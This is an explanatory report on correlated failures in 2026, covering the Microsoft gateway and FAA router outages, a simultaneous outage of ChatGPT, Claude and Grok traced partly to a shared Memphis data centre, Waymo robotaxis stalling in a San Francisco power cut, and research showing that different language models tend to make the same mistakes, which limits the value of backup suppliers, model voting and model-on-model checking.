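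The cause was a defect in a July update to Microsoft's gateway servers, which pass customers' traffic on to its services. Under heavy load, the defect made tasks inside Windows queue for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the update passed its load tests because Microsoft ran them mainly on machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem is worse on machines with more. CrowdStrike's tests had also missed the condition that triggered its failure.

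Microsoft (2026) identifies three conditions that triggered the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted to the Exchange Online gateways, and North America was at its busiest. The company regards this combination as normal, and the servers would have handled the load without the defect.

With nearly 14% of the capacity missing, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic than usual. When one stopped responding, the automatic rerouting that protects customers when a single server breaks moved its traffic to the next, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and spreading normal traffic over the rest would have given each at least five times its normal share.

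Restarted servers collapsed again under the backlog of traffic. Microsoft can normally undo a bad update quickly, but this one was more than three months old, so the company's tools for reversing recent changes were no use. Engineers had to write a new update, but they could install it remotely, which may be why the recovery took a day rather than a week.

Three months without trouble were evidence only about the conditions that had occurred in that time, although they had looked like good evidence that the July update was safe. Similarly, an AI system that has worked well since a hospital installed it may still fail in its first epidemic.

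### The router in Arkansas

The FAA stopped departures across the United States from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November. Radar feeds and radio links had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reprints the agency's first explanation, that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded its network. The traffic came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network stabilised when L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked traffic from both sites.

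The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave more detail when he testified to Congress on 1 December. L3Harris's technicians had tried to install a new router at El Dorado on 21 October and failed. They tried again on 13 November, had trouble because of a flaw in the fibre-optic line, and went ahead anyway. Bedford said of the installation, "He ultimately forced it through" (Associated Press, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The flood then spread over a backup copper line. Controllers had intermittent faults on both their main and backup links, so the backup was not independent, much like the broadcasters' spare equipment that took its time from GPS.

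The companies disagree about whose fault it was. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and has asked the manufacturer for new software. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, quotes the manufacturer as saying that the router did what the installer had configured it to do. Hanson also notes that in 2009 a technician from Harris, one of the two firms that later formed L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights.

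Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network poorly. He admitted that the FAA had not supervised the contractor closely enough and said people with the necessary skills were hard to find. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department has asked its Inspector General to investigate several issues, including whether L3Harris misrepresented its testing. L3Harris says it will cooperate. The investigation could still change the account of the cause, but nobody is reported to have blamed AI in these hearings.

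### Why the halt was not deadly

Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the halt did not directly cause all of the cancellations. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and all landed safely. The safe state was to keep all other aircraft on the ground, which stranded many people but ensured that unreliable radar could not kill them.

Reaching the safe state still required some working equipment, because the 3,500 crews already in the air needed controllers to guide them down. Controllers could still talk to aircraft and track them because the failure was partial, and some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. If every link had failed at once, pilots would have had to use lost-communications procedures in crowded airspace, and the outcome would have been much less certain.

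Other essential services cannot pause at all. A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, and switching it off causes the blackout that its operators are trying to prevent. Emergency calls cannot wait either. When Falcon crashed computers in July 2024, emergency lines failed in several American states, and callers there had to find other numbers. Dialysis and water supply can be interrupted, but only briefly. Patients can usually wait a day or two for dialysis, and a town with full water tanks can manage for some hours.

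### The banks and the National Security Agency

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, all had outages in the week after the ground stop. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the outages at the banks and the NSA to botched security patches. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that organisations had rushed to install the patches after AI tools found flaws in their software.

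The evidence for this is fairly thin. It consists mainly of that remark and an account in the *Washington Sun*. In *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes that account to three unnamed people who knew about private talks with Congress. In his own statement, Warner called his view preliminary and named no particular system, as IANS notes in *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). The NSA said only that service had deteriorated during scheduled maintenance and that its most important work had continued. Chase blamed an internal software bug. Either explanation could describe a bad patch or something else.

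The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the week's failures were linked, according to Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). This is convincing for Microsoft and the FAA, since a defect from July and a router in Arkansas have nothing obvious in common. The number of outages was also unremarkable. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that the tracking site Downdetector recorded three major outages in the 30 days to mid-November, compared with a typical five. If major outages happen independently at the typical rate, about one week in nine will have three or more by chance. But the week also had the most user reports in a year, nearly six million, so its outages affected many people.

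The banks may be different. Two banks that patch the same newly found flaw in the same week are more likely to fail together because they share a deadline, even if neither depends on the other and no fault passes between them. An investigator who looked for an attacker or a single broken component would find nothing and could reasonably report that the incidents were unconnected.

### Flaws found at machine speed

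AI can make outages more frequent even when it works correctly. A model that can read code at high speed finds flaws in old programs that people have missed for years. Each flaw needs a fix, and each fix might break a working system. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, a record, up from about 170 a year earlier.

Suppose each fix independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage at a particular bank. The table shows how the bank's monthly risk of an outage rises with the number of fixes, and how it changes if hurried testing doubles each fix's chance of causing one.

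| Fixes in a month | Chance that each causes an outage | Chance of at least one outage |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| 1,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 75% |
| 1,400 | 1 in 500 | 94% |

These probabilities are invented, and a bank does not install every fix that Microsoft issues. But most of the increase comes from the greater number of fixes and would occur even if nobody became careless. Fixes can also interfere with one another. Eight times as many fixes make nearly 70 times as many pairs, and testing each fix alone would miss a fault that appears only when two are installed together.

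Finding a flaw has become much faster than testing a fix. A tester has to know which other programs rely on the one that is changing, try the fix on something that resembles the real system, and wait for a quiet time to install it. Jeff Collins, who runs the IT company WanAware, told Forlini that testing remains "stuck at human speed". As in July 2024, the number of people available limits the work. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic.

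Delaying a fix is also dangerous, because attackers have similar AI tools and, once a flaw is publicly known, can use it against anybody who has not yet installed the fix. A bank that tests a fix for a month instead of a day is less likely to have an outage but more likely to suffer a break-in. AI has made the risk of a break-in grow faster with each day of delay, so a sensible bank will test less than it used to and accept more outages. Releasing a fix to a few machines first would reduce the damage from a bad one but leave the other machines exposed for longer.

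Another possible response is to let AI test and install the fixes too. This might well work better than having exhausted engineers approve hundreds of changes a week. But fewer people would understand what had changed when something broke, and it would mean using more AI to address a problem caused by AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned.

### A passing phase

Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts that the surge of fixes is breaking things, but expects it to peak and then decline. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but much better than letting the bridge collapse. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, and each proper fix removes one. If he is right, the outages will be temporary, the patched software will be harder to attack, and trying to slow the patching would be a mistake.

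Some of the experts Walker interviewed doubt that AI had much to do with the outages. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, calls them cascading failures of a kind familiar for decades. That description fits Microsoft and the FAA well, but what happened at the banks is still unclear because far less about it is public.

The weak point in Steinhauer's forecast is that programmers are also using AI to write new code faster than reviewers can check it. New code has new flaws, and better models will probably find subtler ones in the old code too. The forecast decline will come only if people remove flaws faster than they add them. If Microsoft's monthly number of fixes falls well below 1,400 over the next year or two while the AI tools keep improving, that will be some evidence that Steinhauer is right. If it stays near 1,400, banks and agencies will have to treat this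 volume of changes as normal and hire or automate to handle it.

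## The AI outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, ten weeks before the Microsoft and air traffic failures, three of the most widely used AI services were down at the same time: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, made by SpaceXAI, which is owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. All three were working again within about four hours. The outage was too short to show how society would manage without AI, but it is useful evidence about whether competing AI companies fail independently. Many businesses assume that they do, and pay for a second service to use when the first is down.

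### The sequence of events

AI companies announce faults on public status pages. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's entries for that day, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's. The sequence below draws on these entries and on the statements and status notices in WIRED's report. Times are Pacific, three hours behind New York.

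| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:26 | Anthropic began investigating errors in Claude |
| 6:30 | SpaceXAI began investigating an outage of Grok |
| 6:41 | Anthropic said it had found the cause |
| 7:43 | A routing error cut some users off from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |
| 7:58 | OpenAI opened an incident on its status page |
| 8:17 | OpenAI fixed the routing error |
| 8:25 | Only two Claude models were still faulty |
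| 9:16 | Claude was back to normal |
| 9:55 | OpenAI closed its incident |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI declared Grok restored |

Grok's trouble probably started earlier than the table suggests, because Android Authority noticed complaints from about 6:00. Downdetector received more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT at the peak, compared with about 1,400 about Claude and 1,200 about Grok, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Downdetector also received around 500 about Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

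OpenAI may have had one fault or two. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI recorded another period of errors after the routing error. If this is the incident OpenAI opened at 7:58, it began before the routing error ended, and the two may have been the same problem. This affects the estimate of how long all three services were down together. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, puts the overlap at 93 minutes, which counts ChatGPT as faulty until Claude recovered at 9:16. If ChatGPT recovered at 8:17, the overlap was 34 minutes.

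The outage also affected people who had never signed up with these companies. Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code, relies partly on Claude, and Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026) records more than two hours of errors that Cursor blamed on Anthropic. Duke University's *AI* (2026) warned that ChatGPT and any application built on OpenAI's models might fail. The University of Iowa had seen no direct effect on its users but advised them to try other tools for critical tasks.

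### The data centre in Memphis

SpaceXAI blamed Grok's outage on a failure at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose what had gone wrong. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent computers at the centre, but did not name them. Musk said the company was taking action to prevent a repeat.

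Anthropic is one of those partners. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two computing centres, Colossus and Colossus II, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that the deal covers all of Colossus's capacity. Claude and its rival Grok both run partly on SpaceX's computers.

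The timing also points to Memphis. Anthropic and SpaceXAI announced their problems within a few minutes of each other. If Grok has an outage this serious once a month, at a random time, the chance that one would start within ten minutes of a given Claude outage is about one in 2,000. Even if Claude had an outage every day, such a coincidence would happen about once in six years. The monthly rate is a guess, but no plausible rate makes the coincidence likely.

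Anthropic has not confirmed the connection. It attributed the errors to an "infrastructure issue" and declined to comment to WIRED. Notebookcheck finds the silence striking because six days earlier Anthropic had blamed an outside cloud provider for a different fault. Some Claude models recovered well before others, and all of them recovered before Grok did. This could be because Anthropic moved work from Memphis to the computers it rents elsewhere, or because the fault was Anthropic's own. A failure in Memphis is still the best explanation for Claude's errors, though the evidence is circumstantial.

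It does not explain ChatGPT's outage, since there is no sign that OpenAI used the Memphis centre. Some coverage blamed a regional fault in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but Notebookcheck found no such fault in Azure's records. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were running normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that the companies might still share a supplier whose failures do not appear on public status pages.

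Suppliers have brought down AI services before. OpenAI (2025) traced an outage of its websites on 18 November 2025 to a faulty configuration at an outside networking company, evidently Cloudflare, whose failure that morning also hit Claude and the social network X. OpenAI's phone apps and its connections to other companies' software kept working because their traffic took a different route. OpenAI (2026) reports that failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT for several hours on 23 July 2026. As service began to recover, the provider's automatic defences against network attacks disrupted it again.

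### Coincidence or fleeing users

Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that AI outages are common but that it is unusual for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok to fail at once. How unusual depends on how often each one fails. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, almost one a day. At that rate, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one would begin by coincidence during the 2 hours and 50 minutes in which Claude was faulty. Most of those incidents were probably much smaller than the one on 3 September, so the chance of a failure this noticeable was lower. But if a problem in Memphis caused both Claude and Grok to fail, it is only moderately surprising that ChatGPT failed at the same time by coincidence.

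Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity failed on the same morning as ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that Perplexity had more requests than it could handle. The extra requests may have come from ChatGPT's users, but the report does not establish their source.

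An overload of this kind can sustain itself. When a service has too little capacity, it answers slowly or not at all, so people try again and programs automatically resend their requests. These retries add to the traffic, as they did in an earlier outage that OpenAI described. Microsoft's gateways collapsed in a similar way in November.

When an AI service fails, whether its users can overwhelm another service depends on the relative size of the two. For example, if two equally big services each use 70% of their capacity and one fails, the other reaches 105% when half of the failed service's users switch to it. If the same share switched, the other service would need 420% of its capacity if the failed service were ten times as big, but only 73.5% if it were a tenth of the size.

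ChatGPT has far more users than Claude or Grok, so it should have been able to absorb most of the people who left them. User counts can mislead, though, because a programmer running several AI agents may need as much computing as hundreds of people asking questions. ChatGPT also failed more than an hour after the other two, although people can switch chatbots in a few seconds. Gemini would have received some of the same users, but Google reported no outage.

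OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error, which does not entirely rule out overload. Routing determines which computers handle each request, and a mistake can send too many requests to too few machines. OpenAI (2026) describes this happening on 14 July, when a configuration change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on part of its capacity for about 40 minutes. On 3 September, extra users could have turned a small routing mistake into a visible failure. But a routing mistake can also cause a visible failure without extra users, and the evidence for a sudden rush of users is weak.

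The evidence fits a common cause for the Claude and Grok failures, and mostly coincidence for ChatGPT's. In the days after the outage, none of the companies said the failures were connected. A firm that had paid for both Claude and Grok might have believed it had two independent suppliers, but at least that morning, they probably were not independent.

### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose a firm can use either of two AI services, and each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. That rate is close to the downtime Notebookcheck gives for the 90 days to early September, which was 0.36% for ChatGPT and 0.6% for Claude's website.

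If the two services fail independently, the second is down for 0.5% of the time that the first is down. The firm is then without AI for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes, which is a two-hundredth of its downtime with one supplier.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime has a cause that takes down both at once, such as a failure in a shared data centre. Those failures alone leave the firm without AI for 0.05% of the year, or 4.4 hours. The other nine-tenths is still independent and overlaps for about 11 minutes. The total is roughly 4.6 hours, about 20 times as long as before.

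This calculation is an example of the beta-factor model. Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American reactor company General Atomic, introduced the model in the mid-1970s to estimate how often backup safety systems would fail together. It divides each system's failures into those that strike it alone and those that strike every copy. If *q* is the share of the time that one service is down, and β (beta) is the fraction of that downtime with a common cause, then

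share of time both are down ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The term β*q* is the downtime from common causes, and the squared term is the chance that two independent failures overlap. When *q* is small, its square is much smaller, so β*q* makes up most of the total even when β is small. The table shows the results for services that are each down 0.5% of the time.

| Suppliers | Share of downtime with a common cause | Time without AI in a year |
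|---|---|---|
| One | – | 44 hours |
| Two | None | 13 minutes |
| Two | 1% | 39 minutes |
| Two | 10% | 4.6 hours |
| Two | 50% | 22 hours |
| Three | 10%, affecting all three | 4.4 hours |

Adding a third supplier that shares the common cause would cut the firm's time without AI by only about 11 minutes a year. The firm would gain much more by finding two suppliers with less in common. If the common share were 5% instead of 10%, a firm with two suppliers would be without AI for about 2.4 hours a year.

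Customers can't easily work out β for AI services, because they can't see which data centres, networks and software their suppliers share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that unless the cause of overlapping failures is clear, companies cannot assess how concentrated their dependence is or how likely a repeat is. Suppliers can also change their arrangements without telling customers. A firm that chose Claude and Grok in April 2026 because they were independent of each other would no longer have had independent suppliers by the summer.

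The September outage allows a very crude estimate of how much downtime is common to both ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT was down for about 467 minutes in the 90 days to early September, and its outage on the morning of the 3rd overlapped with Claude's for between 34 and 93 minutes. If that was their only overlap, it made up between 7% and 20% of ChatGPT's downtime. Independent failures would have overlapped for only about three minutes over the 90 days. But this is a single event and may have been a coincidence. The comparison is also loose, because the companies average their downtime over many users and models, while the overlap includes every minute in which anything was wrong. At most, the estimate shows that a common share of a tenth is plausible.

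The model also treats β as a fixed property of the two services, although customers can raise it by all choosing the same fallback. If thousands of firms set their software to switch automatically from one service to another, the second may fail within seconds of the first, even if the two share no equipment. A fallback that works when one firm tests it during low demand may fail when everyone needs it. AI companies could keep spare capacity for such surges, but somebody would have to pay for expensive computers that usually sit idle.

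A firm also needs to be able to switch. Ticong notes that software built for one company's AI cannot switch to another's unless programmers have prepared it to, and suggests that firms test this by temporarily removing their main model. Staff should then be able to finish the same task without asking for new passwords or waiting for an engineer.

The formula gives the total time without AI but not how that time is divided among outages. An average of 4.6 hours a year could mean a dozen short interruptions annually or a single outage of almost two days once a decade. Most offices would hardly notice the short interruptions, but the long outage could exhaust a hospital's buffers. The formula also leaves out silent errors, which a second supplier doesn't protect against if both companies' models make the same mistake.

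### What people lose when AI disappears

An outage can serve as a natural experiment, in which something outside researchers' control takes AI away from some people but not others. The best-known case resulted from a ban. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, studied the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in the Italians' output after the ban with the change elsewhere, to account for holidays or busy periods common to all the countries. They reported that the Italians' output fell by around half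 in the first two working days and then recovered.

Italians also began searching for ways round the block and made more use of Tor, a network that can hide which country a user is in. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly got round the ban but lost working time doing it. If so, the programmers recovered because they had regained access to ChatGPT, and their recovery doesn't show that they could manage without it.

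A fall of half is suspiciously large, because ChatGPT was only four months old and many programmers were not yet using it for work. Even if a third of them had been using it and all of those had stopped working, average output would have fallen by only about a third. The economists' later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's bad answers, which were common in early 2023.

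The Italian ban is poor evidence about how much output a software company would lose today. The Italian programmers had written code without ChatGPT the previous autumn, and they used it mainly to answer questions in a chat window. Programmers in 2026 give whole tasks to AI agents, and some have never worked without AI.

A later study, *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025) by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, examined trading in American shares during ChatGPT outages. Investors traded less while ChatGPT was down, and the drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of the news. The gap between the prices at which traders offered to buy and sell shares also narrowed. Traders usually widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do, so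 the best-informed investors may have been among those who traded less.

Studying many outages is better than studying a single ban, because an unrelated event in one week is less likely to distort the result. However, outages are not perfectly random, since ChatGPT may be more likely to fail when demand is high, and demand may be high on days with a lot of financial news. Trading would normally be heavy on those days, so this would tend to hide a fall in trading rather than create a false one.

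The result shows that some investors had made AI part of their work, but not that they needed it. An investor who waits two hours for ChatGPT to come back and then buys the same shares loses very little. One who reads the company's announcement instead loses some time but can still work without AI.

### Hours and weeks

Effects measured over a few hours or days can be larger or smaller than the effects of losing AI for weeks. They can be larger because people put off work that they will soon catch up on. A programmer whose AI fails at ten in the morning may hold a meeting and write the code after lunch, so output falls to nothing for that hour but hardly changes over the week. Multiplying the loss in one hour by the hours in a month would therefore greatly exaggerate the loss from a month without AI. People would also change how they work during a long outage, as some drivers and dispatchers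 would if they lost satellite navigation for a long time.

But people can postpone work only for a while. A hospital that makes its rotas two weeks ahead would lose nothing in a one-day outage, but in an outage of more than two weeks it would have to make a new rota by hand, with staff who may never have made one. Short outages also end before anyone discovers what the AI had been doing in the background. AccComp's accountants took about a year to discover what their old program had been doing.

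Italy's programmers could get round the ban because ChatGPT was still running everywhere else. That would not work if the service itself failed. If several companies' services stayed down for weeks, for instance because a war had destroyed data centres, users would have few others to switch to, and employers could no longer deal with the outage by asking customers to try again in the afternoon.

An employer could learn more by running one department without AI for a month, with enough supervision to prevent serious mistakes. This would reveal tasks the AI had been doing unnoticed and show whether staff improved with practice. But the trial would understate how hard a general failure would be, because other departments, suppliers and customers would still have AI.

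## When many copies of one system make the same mistake

AI can also fail many people at once while every data centre is working. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo operates hundreds of driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice before crossing.

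The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sent so many requests at once that they created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve round them. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology law, notes that staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the support system treats each car separately.

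Police directed traffic by hand, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Waymo suspended service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. A taxi is in a safe state when parked, but not when stopped in an intersection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire.

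### Why the support team fell behind

Suppose a company has 600 cars, and on a normal day each sends a request to staff about once every five hours. That makes about 120 requests an hour. Each request takes a minute to answer, so a team of five can handle 300 an hour. If the cars' requests are independent of one another, the hourly number will rarely fall below 90 or rise above 150, and the team will seem more than large enough.

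In a citywide power cut, each car might send a request after every 12 minutes of driving. Staff would receive about 50 requests in the first minute and answer five. Within a quarter of an hour, nearly two-thirds of the fleet would be stopped. The queue would stop growing only because stopped cars send no new requests. About 535 cars would then be waiting at any time, each for an hour and three-quarters, for an answer that takes staff a minute to give. To keep up, the company would need nearly 50 staff.

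Records of normal days give little warning of trouble that hits everyone at once. Any AI that passes its difficult cases to people can overload them when many cases become difficult at the same time. For example, a hospital's prescription checker might refer one order in fifty to a pharmacist in an ordinary month and one in three during an epidemic of an unfamiliar disease.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. In the invented case, a team of five could keep up only if each car went about two hours between requests. Reducing requests would strand fewer cars, but it would also make it harder for a person to catch a mistake that every car is making.

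### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Waymo's cars all run one company's software, so it is unsurprising that they got stuck in the same way. Taxis from five companies might cope better if their software had trouble with different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models make different mistakes. It uses the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard, the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of how well CVs matched job descriptions.

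Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. They excluded correct answers because two good models agree whenever both are right. On HELM, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

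These comparisons somewhat exaggerate how alike the models are. If a question has one especially tempting wrong option, two unrelated models may both choose it. But tempting options cannot easily explain why some pairs of models matched much more often than others. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

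One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A customer who bought both as a safeguard and compared their answers would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. More accurate models had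 higher scores, even though Goel and colleagues compared each one only with models of similar ability from other developers.

Better models can fail together less often even when they share a larger proportion of their errors. Suppose two old models are each wrong on 30% of questions and both wrong on 10%, while two new ones are each wrong on 5% and both wrong on 3%. Joint failures have fallen by more than two-thirds, but the second new model is right on only 40% of the questions that the first gets wrong, compared with 67% for the old pair. People who used one new model to check the other would miss fewer errors in total, but would be less likely to catch any given error.

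### How much a second opinion is worth

Companies often have several models vote on an answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence contradicts another. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. A standard formula converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent voters:

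effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli's figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions, so people's errors are not independent either. People also disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

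A vote among models can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often.

Models in a large group can also all fail together more often than comparisons of pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. With so few problems involved, a few mistakes in the answer key or the grading could explain part of the difference.

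An obvious remedy is to buy the second model from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. If two models each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), then

share of false claims that both accept = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The share of false claims that both models accept is the overlap that would occur by chance plus the extra overlap from shared causes, as in the two-supplier calculation for outages. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%.

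Gorbett and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 15 real models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A hospital choosing a second model to check prescriptions should therefore probably care more about the model's accuracy than about who made it.

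Buyers can also look for differences in how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of models' answers together, much as a computer compresses files. Answers that share more structure take up less space. Groups of five models chosen to have little in common produced about a tenth fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups, though most of the shared errors remained.

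A hospital can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must be making the same mistake. This test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It misses consistent errors, such as when both models say that 61 is larger and deny that it is smaller.

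### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This method would be extremely reliable if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and was told not to discuss the work with the others.

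Of the 27 programs, 23 each passed more than 99.9% of a million tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. Some of the students who wrote them had forgotten, for example, that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees.

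Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) have since repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They replaced the students with AI agents from several companies and had the agents write in three programming languages.

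| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests in which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents wrote code for the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages.

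Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in the million tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, because at least two of their members made the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. This probably applies to AI too, but Goel and colleagues found that models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend among stronger models. Other likely causes are shared training data and methods. Most large models learn from much of the same public text, so a common misconception can end up in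 all of them. Developers then train them further in similar ways, sometimes on the output of other models, and Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Companies may also build their products on the same supplier's model. Nobody has established how much each cause contributes.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse

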